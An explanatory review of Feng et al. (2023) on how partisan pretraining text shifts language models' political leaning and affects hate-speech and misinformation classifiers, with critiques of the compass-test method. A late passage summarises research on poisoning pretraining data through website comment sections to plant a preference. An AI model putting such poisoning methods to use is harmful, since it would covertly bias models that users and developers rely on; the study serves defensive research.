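# Feng et al. (2023) on political bias in language models, from pretraining data to hate-speech and misinformation detection

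## The study's question and its measure of political leaning

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* is a 2023 paper on political bias in language models, the word-predicting programs behind chatbots and many text classifiers. Shangbin Feng and Yulia Tsvetkov of the University of Washington wrote it with Chan Young Park of Carnegie Mellon University and Yuhan Liu of Xi'an Jiaotong University. It won a best paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, held in Toronto that July.

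Feng et al. (2023) studied whether language models pick up a political leaning from ordinary political text, and whether classifiers built on those models then make more mistakes about some groups of people, or some news outlets, than about others. Language models learn from news, forums, books and encyclopedias. Much of that text takes a political side without being hateful, so filtering toxic material out of the training data would not remove it. The researchers chose classifiers for hate speech and misinformation because unfair predictions are especially harmful in those tasks.

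The study connects the text a model trains on, the political leaning the model shows, and the errors of the classifiers built on it. Earlier work had mostly connected the training text to only one of the other two. "Leaning" means only the position a model's answers to political statements give it, and doesn't imply that the model has beliefs.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict missing or next words in a very large body of text. Further pretraining continues this process with a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen body of text. Feng and colleagues used it to make left-leaning and right-leaning copies of the same model. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, such as posts marked hateful or harmless. Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers and human or automated preferences.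 A model that has not had post-training is called a base model.

Feng and colleagues needed two ways of getting answers from language models. Generative models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-4, can reply to a question by continuing the text, but encoder models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, fill in masked words and cannot write a reply.

### From 62 statements to two scores

Both methods use the political compass test, a public online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children". The respondent can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, but there is no neutral option. The test weights the answers and adds them up into two scores, each from -10 to 10. The social score, s_soc, runs from liberal to conservative, which the test calls libertarian and authoritarian. The economic score, s_eco, runs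 from left to right.

The questionnaire's website calculates the scores and does not show the weights it uses. The code that Feng and colleagues released opens a browser, enters the model's answers and leaves the site to display the result. Other researchers use a reverse-engineered copy of the scoring. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which 17 statements count toward the economic score and 45 toward the social one, and each axis has its own starting offset and divisor.

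For an encoder model, Feng and colleagues put each statement in a prompt that ended "I ___ with this statement" and took the ten most probable words for the blank. After looking through the output for 100 examples, they had prepared two word lists, one with forms of agree, support, believe, accept, approve and endorse, and the other with forms of disagree, oppose, deny, refuse, reject and disapprove. They summed the probabilities of the words on each list. They classed the answer as agreement or disagreement depending on which sum was larger, and as "strong" if the normalised difference between the sums was above 0.3.

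Suppose, for example, that a model's ten words for the statement on taxing the rich include "agree" at 0.30, "agreed" at 0.04 and "support" at 0.02, against "disagree" at 0.12 and "disagreed" at 0.02. The other five words are on neither list and drop out. The sums are 0.36 and 0.14. If normalising means dividing each by their total of 0.50, the shares are 0.72 and 0.28, the gap is 0.44, and the response counts as "strongly agree". Sums of 0.26 and 0.24 would give a gap of 0.04 and a plain "agree", although they are nearly equal. The threshold also treats the certainty of a prediction as the strength of an opinion, which is more a convenient assumption than a finding.

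Generative models received the same opening request, then the statement, then the words "Your response:". Feng and colleagues generated replies ten times, with a different random seed each time, though the notes to their code mention five runs. A stance detector then estimated whether each reply implied agreement or disagreement with the statement. The detector was BART, an existing language model, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences labeled for whether the first implies the second.

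Some replies are much easier to judge than others. A large version of GPT-3 replied "I strongly agree with this statement" to the statement that a one-party state avoids the arguments that delay progress. GPT-2's reply to the statement that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker began with "There is a great diversity of women entrepreneurs".

Three graduate students checked the detector by hand on 110 replies. They found a clear stance in 80, and the detector was right on 97% of those. The students agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 (this measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The detector's confidence averaged 0.90 on the clear replies and 0.76 on the 30 unclear ones, so the researchers discarded every reply with confidence below 0.9 and averaged the rest.

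That filter removes much of the noise, but the 97% covers only replies that people had found clear, and more than a quarter of the sample was unclear. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried the same kind of detector on answers from 11 newer models and judged its performance unsatisfactory. After they fine-tuned it on 1,320 hand-labelled answers, its F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, roughly doubled to 0.93. Their task was harder because the detector also had to recognise neutral and unrelated answers, which Feng and colleagues' two-way scheme has no category for.

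### Where the models fell

The study covers 14 model families, from BERT and RoBERTa to LLaMA, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and its appendix lists 26 separate versions. These fall in all four quadrants of the compass. BERT and its relatives score as more socially conservative than the GPT models. The paper offers explanations for this difference based on both pretraining and later training. Versions of one family that differ only in size can also score noticeably differently, as with BART and with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT.

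The models' average distance from the centre is 2.97 on the social axis and 0.87 on the economic one, with standard deviations of 1.29 and 0.84. Feng and colleagues interpret this as greater bias on social issues, and suggest the reason is that people discuss social issues more than economic ones on social media. However, a point on one axis may not equal a point on the other, because the two scores are based on different numbers of statements with different weights.

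The researchers measured the BERT and GPT models with different procedures, which weakens the contrast between the two groups. For most of the social statements, including those on spanking, the death penalty and religious values in schools, agreeing is the conservative answer. A model that tends to agree would therefore score as socially conservative whatever text it had learned from. If models agree more often when filling a gap than when writing a reply, some of the difference between the groups comes from the procedure. Feng and colleagues did not test this, though later work on two chatbots makes it plausible.

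### Tests of the measure

Feng et al. acknowledge that the questionnaire concentrates on Western debates, that it reduces politics to two axes when other theories divide it differently, and that critics have complained of unclear scoring, vague statements and a libertarian slant. Faulborn and colleagues add that nobody has documented how its makers developed or pretested the items, and that some items have little to do with politics ("Astrology accurately explains many things").

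Feng and colleagues also checked how much wording affected the results. They ran four models with seven versions of the prompt, such as "What is your opinion on the following statement" and "How do you feel about the following statement". They also used six paraphrasing programs to reword the 62 statements in a separate test. They called the results "moderately stable" and found the large GPT-3 model the most stable. None of these checks reversed a statement, so they would not reveal a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

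*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of this approach. It found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, ten of which forced the model to choose one of the four answers. When the paper's own experiments did not force a choice, the ten chatbots tested often declined to make one. Three of four GPT versions never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid answers, the chatbot stressed that it could not express an opinion.

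The forced answers changed with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statements, its economic score went from -1.5 to -3.2 and its social score from -1.9 to -4.4. Röttger and colleagues note that this shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements.

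The answer format also affected the results. The authors asked GPT-3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral to write short opinion pieces on the same statements. The majority answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free writing on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed in the opposite direction. On the social axis, most changes moved the models towards the libertarian end, as one would expect if multiple choice encourages agreement and agreement usually counts as conservative.

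The criticism of forced choice mostly doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues. Theirs was one of only two studies in the review that let models answer freely, and Röttger and colleagues give them credit for it. The criticism about wording does apply. A rephrasing that changes an economic score by 1.7 points moves it nearly twice the average economic distance from the centre in the 2023 results. GPT-3.5 stayed in the same quadrant throughout, so a model far from both axes may stay in its quadrant when the wording changes. But for the many models close to the economic centre, the side they fall on could depend on the prompt.

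Feng and colleagues had already answered the criticism of the questionnaire. They wrote that their method works with any theory, test or questionnaire, and they reported similar findings with the 8 Values test. That is a fair answer to complaints about the 62 statements, but it doesn't address the prompt, because even a better questionnaire has to be presented to the model in some particular wording.

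Faulborn and colleagues' experiment bears on both halves of that. They put 89 statements to 11 models, some from the compass test and some from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, long-established academic surveys. They wrote three versions of each statement, one of them with its political meaning reversed, and ten ways of asking. With three runs of each combination this came to 88,110 answers. For each political side d they computed

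Bias_d = (share of answers agreeing with side d) − (share disagreeing),

and then the total, (Bias_right − Bias_left) / 2, which runs from -1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides and so 0 overall. This removes the agreeing habit that the compass test can mistake for conservatism.

The models ranked similarly on the two questionnaires, with rank correlations of 0.6 on the cultural dimension and 0.71 on the economic one. GPT-3.5 showed a larger leftward bias on the compass test than on the academic survey. Its answers to individual items could also point in opposite directions, as when it agreed both that people who refuse work should not expect society's support and that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone.

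Base models caused the most problems. The base version of LLaMA 2 came out moderately left when asked for an "opinion" and strongly right when asked to "please respond". The second wording is close to the one Feng and colleagues used, and many of the generative models in their set, including GPT-2, are base models. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, cite a 2026 study by Labat and colleagues that found surveys unusable for base models because the answers varied too much with the phrasing. The 2023 positions of the base models are therefore best read as results for one family of prompts. This limitation matters less for Feng and colleagues' experiments with partisan text, which compare a model before and after further pretraining under the same procedure, so a fixed distortion in the measure would largely cancel out.

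### How researchers measure leaning now

Researchers still use the compass test, now with more repetition. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons, arguing that models lean the same way across many questionnaires. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the test to seven post-trained open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the prompt. In each model family, the larger models scored further towards the libertarian left, and English prompts drew some of the most left-libertarian answers. Results in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often departed from the pattern, so a model's score in English does not describe the model in general.

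Other researchers study what models write when people use them, instead of giving them a questionnaire. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 3,916 writing requests from real conversations ("write a blog about") and combined them with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative framings, which produced 2.49 million prompts. They ran a reduced set on eight models, sampled five responses to each prompt, and had another model grade every response from wholly favourable to wholly critical. When the framing was neutral, each model took one stance in at least half its responses on more than 70% of the issues. That stance was often neutral, as on the ethics of abortion.

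For 20 of the issues, *IssueBench* compares the models with American voters who had answered a political website's questions. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. On a scale from -1 to 1, the models' average distance was about 0.3 from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters. On some issues the models' positions fell outside the range between the two parties. Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, for example, while every model leaned clearly against it. The website's users are volunteers and the 20 issues may not represent American politics, but the prompts resemble real use far more closely than a questionnaire does.

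*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) counts how often models' policy recommendations contain the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of Democrats in the US Congress and the 1,000 most typical of Republicans. Chen (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, has models predict votes on real parliamentary motions (2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish) and compares the predictions with how the parties voted. Chen finds that recent models are left-leaning or centrist and biased against right-conservative parties.

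Lerner and Yvon need no answers at all. They measure how probable a model finds the texts of different parties, which works equally well for base models and assistants. The usual yardstick is perplexity. For a text t of L tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the model gives probability P(t),

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t)).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely next tokens. Because models split text into tokens differently, Lerner and Yvon also use a version that counts characters. Across their study, they tested ten models on texts in 37 languages.

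For party manifestos in ten languages, they ranked five families of parties by how well each model predicted their texts, from 0 points for last place to 4 for first. With an even-handed model, every family would average 2. Nationalist and radical-right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the model, social democrats between 3.0 and 3.3, and conservatives between 2.4 and 3.1. Parties to the left of the social democrats stayed near 2. The pattern favours established parties more than it favours the left. Perplexity also depends on style, topic and how common a kind of text is. A low value therefore shows that a model is familiar with a text, but the model may seldom produce such arguments itself.

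AI companies have begun to publish their own measures of political bias, which concern how a chatbot treats the user more than where it falls on the political spectrum. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes such a test for ChatGPT. The test covers five faults, including dismissing a user's viewpoint and presenting the model's own opinions, as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. A version of GPT-5 scores each response from 0 to 1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed less bias than earlier models and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any. Users seem to see more bias than that. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models.

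Grading is part of the difficulty. Anthropic compares pairs of responses to see whether its Claude models serve both political sides equally well, and uses Claude as the grader. It also had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4, with GPT-5 sometimes rating a pair as even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

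## Further pretraining on partisan news and Reddit posts

A compass score doesn't explain a model's position. To find out whether political text can change that position, Feng and colleagues further pretrained separate copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on text from the left, the centre and the right, then retested each copy on the 62 statements.

### The six corpora

The news articles came from POLITICS, a dataset that Yujian Liu and colleagues published in 2022. Feng and colleagues sorted them using ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies news outlets as left, centre or right. For Reddit, they used lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums that Qinlan Shen and Carolyn Rose published in 2021. The "centre" Reddit posts came from forums that are not about politics, so they represent apolitical talk rather than moderate opinion.

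The six corpora are of roughly equal size. The paper gives these counts for Reddit:

| Reddit corpus | Posts | Average tokens per post | Posts before 20 January 2017 | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 796,939 | 44.50 | 237,525 | 558,125 |
| Centre | 952,152 | 34.67 | 417,454 | 534,698 |
| Right | about 933,000 | 50.43 | 374,673 | 558,400 |

The right-leaning posts are longer, so that corpus holds about 47 million tokens against 35 million on the left, a third more text.

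The researchers also ran a hate-speech classifier over the text and removed whatever it flagged. They did this to avoid creating hateful models, but the filter also matters to their argument, which is about political text that isn't toxic. If the right-leaning posts had been full of slurs against Muslims, for example, a model might have learned to treat slurs as normal, and its later mistakes would have been due to hate speech rather than politics. The filter only partly protects against this problem, because it was a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on tweets and may have missed more hate against some groups than against others. The paper does not report how much text the filter removed from each side.

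Feng et al. trained every copy of a model with the same settings, for up to 20 passes through its corpus. Both models are small by current standards, each with about 125 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

### How far the models moved

Left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the left or liberal side of the compass, and right-leaning text towards the right or conservative side. The largest shift came when RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit posts. Its social score went from 2.97 to -3.03 on a 20-point scale, from moderately conservative to moderately liberal. Most of the other shifts were small. Feng and colleagues suggest that the corpora were too small, or the training too short, to change much of what the models had learned in their original pretraining.

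Further pretraining on the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and its economic score by 0.61. The news corpora changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng et al. conclude that social media has more influence on a model's social values and news has more influence on its economic ones. They speculate that this is because news outlets often report on the economy, while political discussion on social media is more about "culture wars", but they did not count the topics in their corpora to check.

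It is also unclear what the averages mean, because the paper does not explain how they were calculated. The average size of the Reddit shifts cannot be 1.60, since the six-point shift alone would bring the average over three corpora to 2.0, even if the other two had no effect. The figure would make sense if shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but then a left corpus that moved the model two points left and a right corpus that moved it two points right would average zero. Such averages can't be used to determine which sort of text has more influence.

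### Before and after January 2017

Feng and colleagues then split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president, and trained new copies of both models on the earlier and the later text. In most cases, the copy trained on the later text was further from the political centre. They take this as a sign that language models can pick up growing polarisation in news and social media.

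Unexpectedly, RoBERTa scored further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones, and GPT-2 did much the same with right-leaning news. Feng et al. speculate that the models had picked up anti-establishment views on the economy, like those of voters who liked both Bernie Sanders and Trump. That could be true, but a small shift from a single training run could also be due to chance.

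A bigger problem is that the later corpora are larger. The left-leaning Reddit corpus has 2.3 times as many posts after the split as before it, and the right-leaning one has 1.5 times as many. Training on a larger amount of partisan text might move a model further even if the text had not become more extreme. The paper's own explanation for the small shifts in the main experiment, that there was too little text, also suggests that quantity matters. Equal samples from the two periods would have separated the effect of date from that of quantity.

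### The attempt at strongly partisan models

If partisan text shifts a model's political leaning, someone could try to train an extreme model and use it to deepen political divisions. Feng and colleagues tested the most obvious way to do this by giving RoBERTa more partisan text and more passes through it. The model's economic scores stayed close to the centre, and its social scores changed somewhat but did not move towards the extremes of 10 and -10.

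This result makes the unequal corpus sizes in the 2017 comparison a little less worrying, since more text did not steadily produce more extreme scores. It doesn't remove the problem, because the researchers tested only RoBERTa, and its social scores did change with the amount of text.

The test is weak evidence about misuse. To score near 10, a model has to answer strongly on the same side for nearly all the statements that count towards an axis, including those on subjects that partisan posts may rarely discuss. A model could therefore learn a great deal of partisan language and still get a moderate score. Feng et al. warn that other attempts might succeed. They did not release the strongly partisan models, and researchers have to apply for access to the Reddit corpora.

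### What the experiment establishes

The main experiment is well controlled. The copies of each model had the same starting point and training settings, and they answered the same prompt. They differed only in the text they were trained on, so if the copy trained on left-leaning posts scores to the left of the copy trained on right-leaning posts, the text is the likely cause. Comparing finished models such as BERT and GPT-4 cannot show this, because they differ in many ways besides their training text.

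The size of the effect is less certain. The paper reports no margins of error or repeated training runs for the shifts, although it does give margins of error for the accuracy of the classifiers trained later. Another run on the same posts might have produced somewhat different scores.

Most of the shifts are also small next to the 1.7 economic points and 2.5 social points that GPT-3.5 moved when Röttger and colleagues reworded their prompt. All four of RoBERTa's average shifts are smaller than those changes, and only the six-point shift is clearly larger. The comparison is rough, since GPT-3.5 is a different kind of model and RoBERTa answered the same prompt before and after training. But it means a different prompt might have changed the direction of some of the smaller shifts.

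The wording of the statements can also affect a model's answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced contested terms in political questions without changing their substance. This reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of paired items for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models. Partisan corpora differ in vocabulary as well as opinion, so a partisan model may be responding partly to the words in a statement.

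The training could also change how readily a model agrees with statements of any kind. People on Reddit argue a lot, and a model trained on their arguments may fill the blank with "disagree" more often, which would look like a liberal shift on the social axis. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the right-leaning posts also came from Reddit and generally moved the models the other way.

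The experiment gives good evidence that political text can change the measured leaning of two small models, but much weaker evidence about how large the change is or which kind of text has more effect.

### Later experiments with larger models

Later researchers have shifted the political leanings of much larger models, often by training them on questions and answers instead of raw text. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, drawing on right-leaning posts from Truth Social, Trump's social media platform, and left-leaning posts from Reddit. Training on the raw posts did little to move the model on the political compass test.

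The training worked better after a larger Llama model had picked out the clearly partisan posts and written an instruction that each post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples, about a hundredth as many as the posts in one of the 2023 Reddit corpora. Both sets moved the models in the intended direction. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The larger Llama model wrote both answers in each pair, and 2,800 pairs were enough to move a model right and 2,300 to move one left.

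Agiza and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and the right-leaning Llama model scored close to 20. However, their five test prompts, one of them a repeat, asked directly about the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Trump and Sanders, which are the subjects where partisan training is most likely to show. The results were also uneven, as the left-leaning Mistral model called itself "a libertarian" when asked for its ideology.

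Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, ran a more careful experiment with the same preference method. They first tested 15 models for consistency across different wordings and kept the six that passed at least half of the tests. They then trained two of these, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos. Each statement appeared with the answer options in both orders, for 20,000 examples in total. Models trained toward the left had to agree with the left-leaning statements and disagree with the right-leaning ones, and models trained toward the right had to do the opposite. Agreement was the correct answer exactly half the time, so a general habit of agreeing could not produce the shift.

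Weeber and colleagues measured the result with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters to parties. Both models moved in the intended direction on most issues. The shift to the right was much stronger because the models had started out on the left. The effect also carried over from English to German, French, Spanish and Italian with few differences. It was weaker in free writing. When asked for opinionated summaries on four issues, even the right-trained models mostly leaned left, though less than the others.

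Partisan corpora usually differ in subject as well as slant, so it is hard to tell which of the two shifts a model's political leaning. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* by training models on two encyclopedias' versions of the same 52,304 articles. The encyclopedias were Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an AI-written rival that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025. Simulated users then debated the compass statements with each model for five turns, and other models judged how often it accepted the users' arguments. The study did not calculate compass scores.

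Before the extra training, models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Training on Grokipedia reversed this in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The two encyclopedias' articles cover the same subjects, so the choice of topics can't explain the reversal, but they may differ in style as well as politics.

Training can also give one model several leanings. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament wrote for a voting advice website. Each prompt named a party. The preferred answer was a comment by one of that party's candidates, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same question by a candidate from another party.

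ChatGPT gave almost the same progressive answer for all four governing parties when the researchers asked whether the state should do more for equal opportunities in education, while the trained model gave four different answers. For the centre-right FDP, for example, it answered that the cantons are responsible for schools. Across all the questions, its answers for different parties shared about half as many words as ChatGPT's did, and human judges preferred its answers in around 60% of comparisons. A single compass score would describe the trained model poorly, because its position depends on the party in the prompt.

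In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the training text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether outsiders could slip text into pretraining data through websites' public comment sections. Graf and colleagues simulated the process without posting on real sites and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would get through collection and filtering. That share of a web-scale training set would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to one large open dataset.

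Graf and colleagues then pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included a little text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, the models chose the favoured company 19 to 21 percentage points more often. After training on ordinary example conversations, the effect fell to about 7 points in the smallest model and under 3 in the two largest. They did not test political views, which involve many connected opinions, not just a choice between two names.

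## Effects on hate-speech and misinformation detection

To find out whether partisan text also affects practical tasks, Feng and colleagues compared plain RoBERTa and the four copies that had trained further on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts. They fine-tuned all five as classifiers on the same labelled examples with the same settings, so any difference between them should come from the further pretraining or from chance.

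### Where the labelled data came from

The hate-speech data come from *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022), which combined four existing collections of comments from news sites and social media and sorted them into ten target groups. Overall, 30% of the comments are hateful and 70% are harmless. Feng and colleagues used this version and a larger one with three broad categories: race or ethnicity, gender or sexuality, and religion.

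The ten-group version has 159,872 items, of which 63,952 are for testing. The test data include 18,624 items for women and 11,776 for Black people, but only 1,560 for white people, 1,232 for men and 1,224 for Christians. Yoder and colleagues included some hateful posts twice to get enough examples. If copies of a post ended up in both the training and the test data, all the scores would be somewhat too high.

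The origin of the misinformation data is less clear. Feng and colleagues credit it to Wang's *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017), but the dataset in that paper has 12,836 statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, averaging 17.9 tokens, with six grades of truthfulness. Feng and colleagues used 29,556 passages from news articles, with two grades.

The passages almost certainly come from *DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018), whose PolitiFact collection has exactly 29,556 articles. Popat and colleagues entered 3,568 PolitiFact claims into a search engine, took the top 30 results for each, and trimmed the articles they kept to the 100 words most relevant to the claim. The first misinformation example in Feng and colleagues' appendix is also exactly 100 words long.

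In *DeClarE*, each article takes its label from the claim it discusses, so an article that debunks a false claim gets the same label as one that repeats it. One example, which Feng and colleagues present as misinformation from the right, is about Donald Trump's claim that crime was at record levels. The passage contradicts Trump, pointing out that crime in America's largest cities had been falling for two decades. Another passage contains a fact-checker's verdict on Barack Obama, "we rate it mostly false", but its label is "not fake". The classifiers therefore learned to recognise text connected with false claims rather than false articles.

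The scores are also surprisingly high. Popat and colleagues' system correctly classified 67% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. In *Evidence-aware Fake News Detection with Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a BERT classifier given only the PolitiFact claims had an F1 score of 0.60, while plain RoBERTa scored 0.88 in the 2023 study. A likely reason is that the collection has about eight articles per claim. Feng and colleagues' training, development and test sets are almost exactly 70%, 10% and 20% of the articles, which suggests that they split the data by article, not by claim. Nearly every test article would then share its claim with several training articles, and a classifier could do well by memorizing claims. This would help all five classifiers, so it wouldn't by itself explain a difference between left and right.

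### Overall accuracy

Feng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on the two classes (for example, hateful and harmless posts).

| Classifier | Hate speech, ten groups | Hate speech, three categories | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Left Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 |
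| Right news | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 |
| Right Reddit | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 |

The five classifiers score within half a point of each other on the ten-group hate-speech data. They differ more on misinformation, where the right-Reddit model is 2.8 points below plain RoBERTa. Repeated fine-tuning runs varied by only about half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models generally do slightly better than right-leaning ones, and that training on right-leaning Reddit posts hurt performance the most.

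Feng et al. did not run either task with the models they had trained on centrist news or apolitical Reddit posts. All four partisan models did worse than plain RoBERTa at detecting misinformation. Further pretraining on any narrow collection of text might have this effect, by overwriting some of what the model had learned. The right-leaning Reddit corpus is also larger than the left-leaning one, so it may have overwritten more. Testing a model trained on centrist news would have helped separate the effect of partisanship from that of further pretraining.

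The detection scores also don't closely follow the models' positions on the political compass. Plain RoBERTa was already socially conservative before any partisan training, but its detection scores are closest to those of the left-news model. If a conservative leaning made a model worse at these tasks, plain RoBERTa should have performed like the right-leaning models.

### Hate speech by target group

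Feng and colleagues' main claim is that the models behind these averages make different mistakes. They report that left-leaning models do better on hate speech against minorities, such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while right-leaning models tend to do better on hate speech against dominant groups, such as men and white people. In one of their examples, both left-leaning models recognised a hateful post about "race mixing" with Asians, and both right-leaning models missed it. The results were reversed for a joke about priests abusing children, which counts as hate against Christians.

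The left-leaning models were more accurate than the right-leaning ones at detecting hate speech targeting minorities. They averaged 89.9% compared with 88.4% for hate speech targeting Black people, and 90.1% compared with 88.7% for hate speech targeting LGBTQ+ people. These gaps are small, but the test sets are large enough to make them meaningful.

Accuracy does not show what kind of mistake a classifier makes, though. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags:

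precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all hateful posts

Feng and colleagues report recall and precision in an appendix, and these figures change the interpretation of the results. On posts in the Black and Muslim groups, the right-Reddit model has higher recall than the left-news model but lower precision. For the Black group, its recall is 87.39% against 84.67%, and its precision is 76.37% against 82.44%. For the Muslim group, its recall is 89.40% against 85.06%, and its precision is 77.81% against 81.96%.

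The paper gives only percentages, so the approximate counts here are calculated from them. About 3,530 of the 11,776 test posts in the Black group are hateful. The left-news model missed about 540 of these and wrongly flagged about 640 harmless posts. The right-Reddit model missed fewer hateful posts, about 450, but was less accurate overall because it wrongly flagged about 950 harmless ones.

The right-Reddit model flags more posts than the left-news model, with higher recall for nine of the ten groups and lower precision for nine. A classifier usually flags a post when its computed probability passes a threshold, so lowering the left-news model's threshold would also raise its recall and reduce its precision. Results at several thresholds would show how much of the gap reflects a difference in ability.

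The text's source, Reddit or news, also seems to affect recall more than its politics does. Recall on hate speech against Black people is 87.0% and 87.4% for the two Reddit models, and 84.7% and 85.3% for the two news models. The pattern is similar for hate speech against LGBTQ+ people.

Feng and colleagues warn that a moderation system less sensitive to hate against one group would expose that group to more abuse. The right-Reddit model would let through less abuse of Black people and Muslims than the left-news model, but it would remove more harmless posts. Some of those posts may have nothing to do with either group, because Yoder and colleagues filled out each group's data with harmless posts that had no recorded target.

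The evidence on dominant groups is weaker. The right-news model has the highest accuracy on posts about men, at 86.93%, but the right-Reddit model has the lowest, at 83.69%. Both right-leaning models are more accurate than both left-leaning ones on posts about white people, but the right-news model is ahead of the left-news model by only 0.13 points, or about two posts. The left-Reddit model found the most hate against white people, with a recall of 75.94%, but it also raised the most false alarms.

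The clearest advantage for right-leaning models is in detecting hate against Christians. Both left-leaning models found about 272 of the 367 hateful posts, while the right-Reddit model found about 292 and the right-news model about 300. The right-news model was no less precise, so it didn't just flag more posts. With ten groups and four models, however, at least one gap like this might appear by chance.

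Dividing groups into minority and dominant may not be the best way to study these errors. Yoder and colleagues trained classifiers on hate against one group and tested them on the others. F1 scores often fell from over 70 to under 40. Classifiers transferred better between groups in the same category, such as two religions, than between groups with similar social power. Men, white people and Christians did not form a clear cluster. What a classifier learns about hate against Christians may therefore have more to do with religion than with dominance.

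### Misinformation by news outlet

Feng and colleagues also report that left-leaning models are stricter with right-leaning media, and vice versa. They compare the models' accuracy on five left-leaning outlets (HuffPost, the New York Times, CNN, NPR and the Guardian) and five right-leaning ones (Fox News, the Washington Examiner, Breitbart, the Washington Times and National Review).

Feng et al. do not give the number of test articles per outlet, but it can be inferred from the percentages. For Fox, accuracy is 93.10% for the left-news model, 89.66% for left-Reddit, 88.51% for right-news and 91.95% for right-Reddit. The smallest number of articles that fits all four figures is 87, with 81, 78, 77 and 80 classified correctly, respectively. The published precision and recall fit the same total.

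The best and worst models are four articles apart. The two left-leaning models differ by three articles, as do the two right-leaning ones. With 87 articles and an accuracy near 90%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, or about five articles. The Fox results therefore can't show that one side's models are better.

The same method gives totals from 27 articles for National Review to 185 for CNN. Adding up the outlets on each side, with two models judging each article, produces these results:

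| Outlets | Models | Correct judgements | Articles flagged | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | Left-leaning | 402 of 444 (90.5%) | 216 | 18 | 24 |
| Right-leaning | Right-leaning | 396 of 444 (89.2%) | 214 | 20 | 28 |
| Left-leaning | Left-leaning | 1,055 of 1,214 (86.9%) | 477 | 54 | 105 |
| Left-leaning | Right-leaning | 1,075 of 1,214 (88.6%) | 465 | 38 | 101 |

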